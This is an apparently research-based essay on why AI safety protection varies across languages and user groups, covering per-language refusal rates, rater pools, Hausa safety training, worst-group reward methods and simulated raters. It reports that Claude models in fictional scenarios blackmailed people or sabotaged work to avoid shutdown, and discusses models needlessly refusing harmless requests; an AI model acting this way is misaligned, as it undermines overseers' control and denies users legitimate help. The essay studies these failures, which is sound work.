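| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% |

All these rates are good, but English speakers aren't always the best protected, even within one company's models. Opus 4.6 failed to answer safely about 0.9% of the time in English and 0.1% in Arabic, and it refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic. This pattern fits Anthropic's suggestion that the model was slightly more cautious in Arabic and Hindi than in English. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in Korean, failing to answer safely 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% in English.

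Differences between the same seven languages apparently remained minimal, according to *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers these languages too, but its main results combine them. The model answered 94.67% of harmful requests safely without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chatbot, and 99.53% with them. The rate of needless refusal was 0% without the instructions and 0.34% with them.

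A combined figure can mask a serious gap between languages. If each language had the same number of requests, a model could score 94.67% by answering safely 96% of the time in six languages and only 86.7% in the seventh. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 did this, but the combined figure can't rule it out or show whether the chatbot's added instructions help equally in every language. Publishing results for each language, as in February, would answer both questions for these seven languages.

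The list leaves out Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali and Indonesian, as well as all ten languages in AfriGuard. Hausa has about 77 million speakers, roughly as many as Korean, so the number of speakers can't fully explain the selection. The amount of online text may explain more of it. Azime and colleagues report that one large collection of web pages contains about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili but only 25 of Twi and 5 of Wolof. Good results in French or Russian are weak evidence about Twi, because models have had far more French and Russian text to learn from.

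It makes sense for a developer with limited time to start with widely used languages, where a failure would affect many people. But failures are most likely in languages with very little online text. Testing one or two of these as well would take little work and help show how quickly protection weakens.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the list of languages. In February, Anthropic ran the same prompts in every language, which makes the results easy to compare but may miss dangers specific to one country. The company also described these tests as nearly saturated, meaning recent models get almost everything right, and created 140,000 harder prompts in English only.

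Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.04% of the standard harmless requests in English, but 8.5% of the harder ones, often because it treated long explanations of why someone was asking as suspicious. It also refused almost no harmless requests in Korean or Hindi on the standard test, but without harder prompts in those languages, the same problem could have gone unnoticed.

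## Is the rater pool the cause of these gaps?

Suppose a chatbot warns an American who asks in standard English about mixing beer and sleeping pills, but not a student in Dhaka who asks the same question in colloquial Bengali. A developer who blamed the rater pool would hire more Bangladeshi raters. That would help only if the raters' judgments had caused the failure, and it has at least four other possible causes.

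The pretraining data may have contained too little Bengali. The model may process Bengali reasonably well but misinterpret this message, perhaps because of a local name for the pills. It may interpret the message correctly but fail to treat it as dangerous, because all its safety examples were in other languages or styles. The cause may also be the developer's instructions to raters. If those instructions favor short replies without warnings, any pool that follows them will produce the same failure.

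Several causes can act at once, and a shortage of text often leads to misunderstandings. But they predict different patterns:

| Possible cause | Where the gap should appear | What should narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little pretraining text | In harmless tasks as well as risky requests | More ordinary text in the language or dialect |
| Misunderstood messages | Mainly in messages the model can't restate correctly | Rephrasing or translating the message first |
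| Safety prompts that lack variety | In risky requests, even those the model understands | Safety examples in more styles, with the same raters |
| Raters who judge differently | In questions that divide groups, even in standard English | Different raters, with the same prompts |
| Instructions that settle the answer | Wherever the rule is wrong, in any wording | A different rule, with the same raters |

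Most tests across languages use plainly harmful requests, which almost any rater would want the model to refuse. Disagreement between raters therefore doesn't explain well why a model refuses such a request in English but complies in Hausa. It better explains failures on questions that divide people, such as whether suggesting tea for a cough is unsafe medical advice.

### The Bangladeshi raters of InstructGPT

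Over a fifth of the InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality were Bangladeshi, yet the training examples contained little or no Bengali. Customers supplied most of the prompts, including all 31,144 training prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage and most of those for the reward model.

A Bangladeshi rater could help decide which answer ranked higher, but usually didn't write the prompt. However, contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts for the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate good answers, so OpenAI could have asked some of them to write in Bengali.

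These raters may still have influenced the model through their judgments of English answers, for instance by noticing an insult to Bangladeshis that others missed. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much individual raters mattered by dividing their raters into five groups, training reward models on four of them, and predicting the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the left-out raters' choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. Leaving some people out therefore made only a small difference within this pool. But Ouyang and colleagues don't describe the groups as divided by nationality, so each left-out group may have had compatriots among the remaining raters.

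The instructions also covered some of the American assumptions that one might expect an international pool to catch. Raters had to remember that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" isn't necessarily the president of the United States. An American rater who followed this rule could mark down a parochial answer as readily as a Bangladeshi rater could. But a Bangladeshi rater might also notice assumptions that the rule's writers missed.

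Changing the raters and changing the training data are separate interventions. If a developer adds Bengali prompts without hiring anyone who reads Bengali, the raters must skip them or rely on translation, which may hide the difference between a polite question and a slangy one. Hiring raters who read Bengali would not, by itself, have added local terms for Bangladeshi harms to the publicly available safety datasets that contained almost none.

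### Language gaps without human raters

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found gaps between languages in an experiment that used no human preferences. They took two Llama 3.1 models that had lost their refusal behavior and used DPO to train them to refuse again. Language models wrote the harmful requests, refusals and harmful answers, and people only audited a sample. The preferred answer was always a refusal, so answers were judged by the same standard in every language.

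Before this training, the larger model gave harmful answers to 68.7% of harmful requests in six less-resourced European languages, including Polish, Slovenian and Latvian. After training on 2,889 examples, all in English, the rate fell to 9.1%, so most of the protection carried over to these languages. But differences between raters cannot explain why the rate was still 19.8% in Slovenian when it was below 0.1% in English.

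Training on all 12 languages lowered the average rate of harmful answers in the less-resourced ones to 0.8%. That training set was 12 times as large, so the improvement may not be due to the languages alone. Training on 17,334 examples in six high-resource languages gave a rate of 5.2%, which suggests that extra volume helped but didn't make up for the missing languages. But the smaller model gave harmful answers 3.3% of the time after English-only training and 6.0% of the time after training on all 12 languages.

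The researchers also trained copies of the smaller model on one language each, using the same amount of data for every language. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, training on English examples protected speakers better than training on examples in their own language. In Latvian, the model gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training transferred much less well to English, where the model still gave harmful answers 35% of the time.

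This asymmetry fits the pretraining explanation, since a model that knows English best may learn most from English examples. The Latvian examples may also have been worse because models wrote them. English-only training also made the smaller model answer far less often in the user's own language, especially in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe in this test, but it may be of little use to someone who reads only Slovak.

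*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also reports that safety training on high-resource languages alone worked less well than a method that added text in other languages. It attributes the difference to the added text helping safe behaviour carry over from the high-resource languages.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found much larger gaps in Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model. The study sent it translations of the same harmful requests. It also measured how clearly the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, with a score near 1 for clean separation and near 0 for heavy overlap:

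| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

In the last three languages, the model seems to have barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It may have done better in Belarusian than in Yoruba because Belarusian is closely related to Russian, and the model could draw on what it had learned from Russian text. The number of speakers doesn't explain the order, since Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers.

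The table overstates the number of dangerous answers, because a garbled reply also counts as a failure to refuse. By a stricter measure, about 16% of the requests in Belarusian got harmful answers. Poor separation doesn't prove that the model misunderstood Tajik. It might have understood the requests but never learned to connect danger in Tajik with refusing.

Those two possibilities are hard to tell apart because a language that is rare in pretraining is usually rare in safety training too. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls them "distinct, untested mechanisms". To test them, researchers would need to know how much of each language a model was trained on at each stage, and to vary the two amounts separately.

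Zhou and colleagues checked for misunderstanding in requests that mixed English with Chinese or Spanish. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused some versions of a request about 5 percentage points more often than others. The researchers also asked it what the user wanted in each message, and it answered correctly for 70% of them. Among requests it understood in both versions, the gaps were 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause. But the gaps could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. Chinese and Spanish are also among the languages that models handle best, so the result may not apply to Tajik.

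### When a model does the judging

Developers now leave many judgments to models, and a rater pool can't explain those judgments. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which uses a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then learns from the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and a reward model learns from those choices.

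Constitutional AI replaced the human judges of harm, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. Anthropic's human red team had also written many of the harmful prompts, so any gaps in those prompts remained.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still combine data from people with data from models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of Anthropic's training examples written almost entirely by Claude. Claude invented a user's ethical dilemma, improved the wording, wrote an answer, and rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The nationality of Anthropic's raters could have affected these examples only through Claude's earlier training.

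But an AI judge can create language gaps of its own. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, failed more often to judge harmful prompts in African languages than in English. A developer that replaced its raters with such a judge could remove the effect of the rater pool's make-up and still protect Yoruba speakers less well than English speakers.

Written principles can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the principles in those documents, so knowing who rated the examples would not have been enough to predict the result.

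Critics can reply that written principles shift influence from a small group of people to an even smaller one that the public knows less about. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution. Such an announcement is useful, but it can't replace an account of who drafts the rules, who approves them and which languages those people speak.

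The objection has force, but anyone can read and criticise a published principle, whereas a rater's reason for preferring an answer usually goes unrecorded. Still, readers may not notice what a principle leaves out, and the omission affects every example an AI judges by it. If whoever wrote the principle never considered people who share prescriptions, thousands of AI judgments could repeat the oversight, while a few among thousands of human raters would probably notice it.

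Models are also taking over some red teaming. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal in October 2026 to match the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. It used an automated system, which it compared with the bounties on its biological weapons filters. Getting past those filters is a well-defined task, so the result doesn't show that an automated system would notice an unfamiliar local harm like those that students reported in Ghana and India.

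### Does safety training reach beyond its examples?

A narrow set of prompts would do harm only if safe behaviour failed to spread from those prompts to other kinds of message. If it never spread, a developer would need examples in every dialect and style.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether safety training transfers from one kind of situation to another. In fictional scenarios, Claude models from 2025 had sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged their work to avoid being shut down or to pursue a goal. The models were acting on their own with software tools, but nearly all their training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats. The researchers concluded that in situations the safety examples didn't cover, the models mostly reverted to behaviour learned in pretraining. The same might happen when users write in slang that the safety examples lacked, though the study didn't test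 this.

Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. The examples written by Claude, in which a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, worked about as well as that larger set with one twenty-eighth as much text, and improved behaviour more on a broader set of audits. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

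More varied training inputs also helped. In another experiment, the researchers kept users' harmful requests the same but added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions. Training on these versions made the model behave somewhat better in the fictional scenarios, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. A developer could similarly write the same dangerous question in many styles without changing who judges the answers.

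The reward model transferred less well. When the researchers used its scores to choose good examples from the scenarios, the results were even worse than the drop to 15%. They thought the reward model was poor at judging proper behaviour in such situations. A reward model that is adequate for ordinary chats can evidently be unreliable elsewhere.

Other work is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about well-behaved AI didn't carry over to realistic tests of chat and independent work.

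These findings are compatible with the success of the advice examples. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score without improving the separate audits. Transfer seems to depend heavily on what the examples teach, so a developer can't infer from one success that its safety training will work for a new group of users. The advice experiments also varied the situation but not the dialect or language. A model might learn why it should warn people about sedatives and still miss the danger in a language it handles poorly.

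### Crossing raters with prompts

Ali and colleagues changed the raters, and Krasnodębska and colleagues changed the language of the prompts. To compare the two causes directly, researchers would need to change both in one experiment.

The raters must be able to read all the prompts, so a study couldn't compare Bangladeshis with Americans who know no Bengali on Bengali messages. Researchers could instead recruit Bangladeshis under 25 and over 50. Both groups would judge answers to the same 5,000 requests, some risky and some harmless. One version of the requests would be entirely in formal Bengali. The other would divide the same number of requests among formal writing, colloquial Bengali and text-message style. Each request would have the same purpose in both versions, so that the study didn't compare, for example, journalists with friends in trouble.

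This gives four sets of ratings of equal size, which the researchers would use to train four copies of one model. New people from both age groups would then write risky and harmless messages in their own words, and other members of their group would help judge the replies. The results for younger users' risky messages might look like this:

| | Formal prompts | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Older raters | 20% unsafe | 11% unsafe |
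| Younger raters | 18% unsafe | 9% unsafe |

In this invented case, varying the prompts lowers the rate by 9 points with either group of raters, while changing the raters lowers it by only 2. The developer should spend its money on prompts. If the rate with older raters and varied prompts were 19%, and the other three figures stayed the same, varying the prompts would help much only with younger raters. This could happen if older raters didn't understand the slang. The developer would then need to change both the prompts and the raters.

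Detecting a fall from 15% to 10% would take roughly 700 risky messages for each model, or fewer if all the models received the same ones. Comparing models trained on random halves of each rater group would again show how much of a difference could be due to chance.

Researchers could test the role of instructions by running the experiment once with detailed rules and once with only a brief request to choose the better answer. If models trained on different age groups' ratings differed only under the brief request, detailed rules would be enough to remove the effect of who does the rating.

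The four models would share the same pretraining, so this design can't measure the effect of pretraining. If younger users were still worse protected after training on varied prompts and younger people's ratings, the researchers could ask the model to restate the messages it had answered badly. Correct restatements would make misunderstanding an unlikely cause. The researchers could also train one copy of the original model on extra colloquial Bengali and another on the same amount of formal Bengali, then repeat the safety training on both.

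Slang in the harmless messages needs to be counted separately. If most of the slang in the training prompts appeared in dangerous requests, a model could learn to treat slang itself as a warning sign and refuse younger users' ordinary questions.

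## What widens protection, and at what cost?

Developers can create safety examples for languages that have few. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) did this for Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria, Niger and neighbouring countries. They compared the effects of different kinds of data and training in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*.

### Safety training in Hausa

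The researchers used Google Translate to translate 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the public English datasets that contained almost no Bangladeshi harms. Each example had a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Human editors then corrected 3,000 of the translations and left the other 7,000 unedited. They fixed the grammar, adjusted the formality, replaced Western organisations and situations with local ones, and checked that each preferred answer was a proper refusal. They also had to restore the harm in the rejected answers, which machine translation had softened.

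Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that could already follow instructions. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate the preferred answers. In the second, the researchers used DPO to make it favour the preferred answers over the rejected ones. They ran both stages once with the corrected examples alone and once with all 10,000. They then tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in Hausa, with Google's Gemini as the judge:

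| Version | Harmful prompts answered safely | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| Imitation, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Imitation and DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
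| Imitation and DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

The last two columns give half credit for middling answers.

The original model got a perfect safety score because it could barely write Hausa. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, it produced muddled sentences about the shop, and the judge counted this as safe. AfriGuard gives no credit for unusable replies because of this same problem.

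The model learned by imitation to write real refusals in Hausa, but after training on 3,000 examples it also refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts, including a question about the name of the emir of Kano. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples reduced these needless refusals and improved the language of its answers. Even then, the judge rated more than half of the answers to harmful prompts as low quality.

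Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model more precisely when to refuse but made it less fluent. But after DPO the model scored almost the same as the original on every measure, and its sample answers were just as garbled. DPO may instead have undone most of the earlier training. That would also explain why the extra data made so little difference at this stage, although they attribute this to added pairs in which both answers were safe.

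The experiment can't show how much the editors' corrections helped, because it didn't include a version trained on 3,000 uncorrected examples. No native speakers judged the answers, and Gemini seems to have rated fluent answers highly even when the content was wrong. When asked about "dahu", a food made from millet, the version trained to imitate all 10,000 examples described an organisation that looks after animals. Gemini rated that answer helpful and its language high quality. The data gave Hausa speakers more refusals they could read, but there is little evidence that it gave them better information.

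### Training for the worst-off group

A developer that has ratings from several groups must decide how to combine them. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote preserves minority objections, and weighting can correct a group's share of the total, but both still train the model for an average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training for whichever group is worst off. They train a separate reward model for each group and maximise

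(lowest average reward among the groups) − β × (drift from the starting model).

Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and a developer can choose between three ways of answering. The table gives the share of users who would be satisfied:

| Way of answering | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 74% |
| C | 71% | 71% | 71% |

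Training for the average would choose A. If only A and B were available, the worst-case rule would choose B, which out of 1,000 users would satisfy 60 more people in the minority and 120 fewer in the majority than A. Many people would accept that trade. But if C were also available, the rule would choose C, which would satisfy only two more people in the minority than B and 32 fewer in the majority. The rule doesn't depend on group size, so a group with 1% of users could have the same effect.

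The developer also needs to know which raters belong to which group. When it doesn't know, Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They then retrain each model on its assigned raters and repeat the process. GPT-4 simulated 60 raters from two groups, following instructions that gave the groups different preferences, and the method sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. Real groups overlap much more, as the DICES ratings showed. Sorting raters by their choices might also separate those who like long answers from those who like short ones, and miss the groups the developer wants to protect.

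Satisfaction is harder to compare between groups than the formula makes it look. Adding 10 points to all of one group's scores would not change the choices its reward model predicts, but it would make the group look very satisfied. The developer could instead measure how much each group's score has improved since training began. The rule would then favour the group that had gained the least, which may not be the worst-off group.

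In the main experiment, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, ordinary training gave the smaller group win rates of 45–46%, slightly worse than before training. MaxMin-RLHF raised that group's win rates to 56–60%, and the larger group lost nothing. However, MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. Ordinary training on an equal mix came within 2 to 8 points of it for the smaller group, a gap that could be due to chance with so few prompts. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from balancing the data.

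Later work found that the method does badly when the minority is small, because the minority's separate reward model has too little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) estimated that a minority needs to supply about 20% of the data before the method serves it roughly as well as the majority. The paper's alternative trains one part of the reward model on everyone's data and adds a small part for each group to learn how that group differs. When the minority supplied 1% of the data on film reviews, this raised the minority's score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a model trained on the groups' exact preferences. But on mathematics problems, the original method did better once the minority's share reached 15%. Both groups were artificial: formulas scored the answers for qualities such as length and cheerfulness.

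Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained small models to match the opinion-survey answers of people in different countries, or of different groups of Americans. They compared the worst-case rule with their own adaptive method, which gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far but always gives some to the others. When Llama 3.2 3B ranked the possible answers to American survey questions, the worst-off group scored 0.294 under the worst-case rule and 0.285 under the adaptive method. But the average over all groups was much lower under the worst-case rule, at 0.434 against 0.499. This trade-off resembles the choice of C over B.

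In most of the other tests, the adaptive method did better on average and for the worst-off group, so concentrating on one group at a time isn't always best even for that group. The worst-off group also isn't always one people think of as disadvantaged. Among eight American groups that Srewa and colleagues examined in detail, men had the lowest score after training. The targets in this study were a model's predictions of each group's answers, which adds another source of error.

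These methods also have practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models is expensive and that competing objectives can make training unstable. More importantly, none of these experiments measured protection. If the worst-off group disliked warnings about alcohol and sleeping pills, a rule that maximised its satisfaction could remove the warnings for everyone. For safety, a developer could instead try to reduce the rate of harmful answers in whichever group has the highest rate, while limiting needless refusals. Those rates are also easier to compare between groups than reward scores.

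### Answers that raters never see

Recruiting more varied raters won't help much if they all have to choose between similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose among four answers, three expressing different values and one that was Llama 3.3's usual reply. The study then placed these choices, along with 21 models' answers to the same requests, on the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

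People's preferences varied widely in every country, but in English all 21 models gave mostly secular answers that valued self-expression. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range of the models' answers. That figure may understate how many people like what models write, because it excludes cases where someone chose Llama's usual reply. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

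In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular reply. If all four answers shown to a religious rater are secular, the rater can only pick the best of them, and the dataset records it as the preferred answer. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. If the draws were independent, about 4% of single answers were traditional. Adding raters would only add more judgments of the same narrow sets.

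Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by telling one model to write four together that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then trained models on the PRISM prompts to favour particular values. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely changed the models' behaviour, but models fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time.

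GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and judged the results in both cases, so the experiment isolates the effect of the answers but does not test the effect of recruiting different people. For the Community Alignment dataset itself, 3,603 people in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons between varied answers, two-thirds of them in languages other than English.

A safety version would need answers that differ in how they handle risk. For the question about beer and sleeping pills, one answer might give a short warning, another might ask how many pills the user has taken, and a third might refuse to discuss someone else's prescription. Raters could then show which kind of caution they find useful.

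### Can a model stand in for missing raters?

A developer that can't recruit members of a group might ask a model to answer as they would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models. The models rated English texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale, with or without instructions to judge as, for example, a Black woman. The paper compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings from members of the group. A perfect match scores 1, and moving every rating one step further away lowers the score by 0.25.

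Without a profile, the models best matched White and college-educated raters. Among models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile slightly improved the match for White people and men but worsened it for women and for Black and Asian people. The effect was largest for offensiveness, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. The drop for Black raters is like moving about 30% of the ratings one step further from the real ones.

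The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.052 above the average, but telling a model to judge as a Black person raised its scores by 0.080. Women's scores were almost exactly average, yet the female profile raised the models' scores by 0.039. In models without instruction training, profiles slightly improved the match for every group. Larger models were no easier to steer, but the largest had 70 billion parameters, so the test doesn't rule out better results from the strongest current models.

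In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small models rate harmful content and compared the models' patterns of disagreement with those of people from many countries. In most comparisons, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the least similar to the models, although they were the largest group in the rater pool. The researchers conclude that adding more raters from a group is not enough to make models match it. But they hadn't trained the models on these people's ratings, so the group's size could not have affected the match.

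The difference was also small. About 22% of these men were among the quarter of raters most similar to the models, compared with the 25% expected if their group made no difference. With 169 men, that is a shortfall of about six people, which could easily be chance. Repeating the comparison with other models adds little evidence, because it uses the same men each time. When Lai and colleagues based the models' profiles on the same comments these men had rated, the share ranged from 13% to 27% across models.

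In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) used models for every step. One model sorted prompts by type of harm, another wrote extra ones, and three more rated how risky each prompt was in light of a demographic profile. Their benchmark, Demo-SafetyBench, has 43,050 entries based on DICES. That total equals 350 × 123, the number of individual ratings that Aroyo and colleagues first collected for their 350 conversations, so the benchmark probably contains far fewer different prompts.

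The researchers present GPT-4o's consistent ratings and low sensitivity to the profiles as signs of reliability. But a model that ignored the profiles would have no sensitivity to them and would be useless as a stand-in for different groups. GPT-4o's average risk score was 0.36 with profiles of people aged 18 to 25 and 0.46 with profiles of people over 40. Nobody compared these scores with the judgments of people in those age groups, so it's impossible to tell whether the difference is realistic.

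Simulated raters can't yet replace raters from groups missing from the pool. A developer needs real ratings from a group to check whether its simulation of that group is accurate, and it has the fewest ratings from the groups it most wants to simulate. Simulations could still help it decide which answers to show real people first, such as those on which the simulated groups disagree. It should also show people a random sample of the other answers, since a model may wrongly predict that everyone will agree.

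### What a wider pool costs

The Community Alignment raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took two minutes, the dataset would have taken about 7,800 hours and cost $220,000 to $700,000 in pay. A large AI company could afford that, but most university groups could not. Having five people judge every item instead of one would multiply the cost by five. Finding, training and checking raters in a new language adds costs that don't shrink much when the group is small.

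Widening protection also exposes workers to distressing material. The editors in the Hausa project had to rewrite softened descriptions of violence and abuse to make them harmful again, which probably demands closer attention than reading them. They could flag or skip examples, and colleagues reviewed their work. Many of the students who red-teamed image generators in Punjab used the counselling they were offered. In STAR, attackers from the targeted group succeeded no more often than others, so a developer testing for known kinds of abuse could spare members of that group some of this exposure by having other people write the attacks and asking the group only to judge the replies.

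The law can limit whom a developer recruits, as it did for InstructGPT. American law generally forbids employers from choosing workers by race, sex or religion, and European law restricts the collection of data about ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A company can still require a skill that the job needs, such as reading Hausa, and it can advertise in more places. It can also recruit widely and balance the data afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues did by selecting 2,215 of their raters to form groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. But this only works if enough people from each group join and share those details.

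### When local judgment leaves people out

Consulting people in a country can reduce protection for minorities there. Before translating their data, Lemofouet and colleagues removed four categories of examples, including privacy violations, because they considered them Western concerns or unimportant locally. Privacy may matter most to people who would be in danger if their neighbours knew more about them, such as someone who has secretly left their religion. The model might still refuse to help expose that person because of what it learned in English, but its Hausa training would have no examples about privacy violations.

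Using local raters could also leave a small, despised minority unprotected. If only its members object to an insult, a majority vote will nearly always overrule them. Training for the worst-off group would help only if the developer knew who belonged to the minority, and its members may have good reasons not to disclose that they belong to it.

Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority offers a partial answer. Local raters can explain that a phrase is a slur, or that a rumour could start a riot, without having the authority to decide whether the minority deserves protection. The developer would apply the same rules against harassment and incitement everywhere and use local knowledge to recognise violations. But this leaves a company's staff with the final say over people in countries where few of those staff have lived, and that problem is one reason to recruit raters more widely.

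Letting every group add protections but not remove them would avoid some of that problem, but it could greatly increase over-refusal. If each of 20 groups objected to a different 2% of harmless answers, the model would refuse 40% of them. Before adopting local ratings, a developer could ask members of the affected minorities to judge answers from models trained with and without those ratings. Emigrants could take part at less risk, although they may not know the latest insults.
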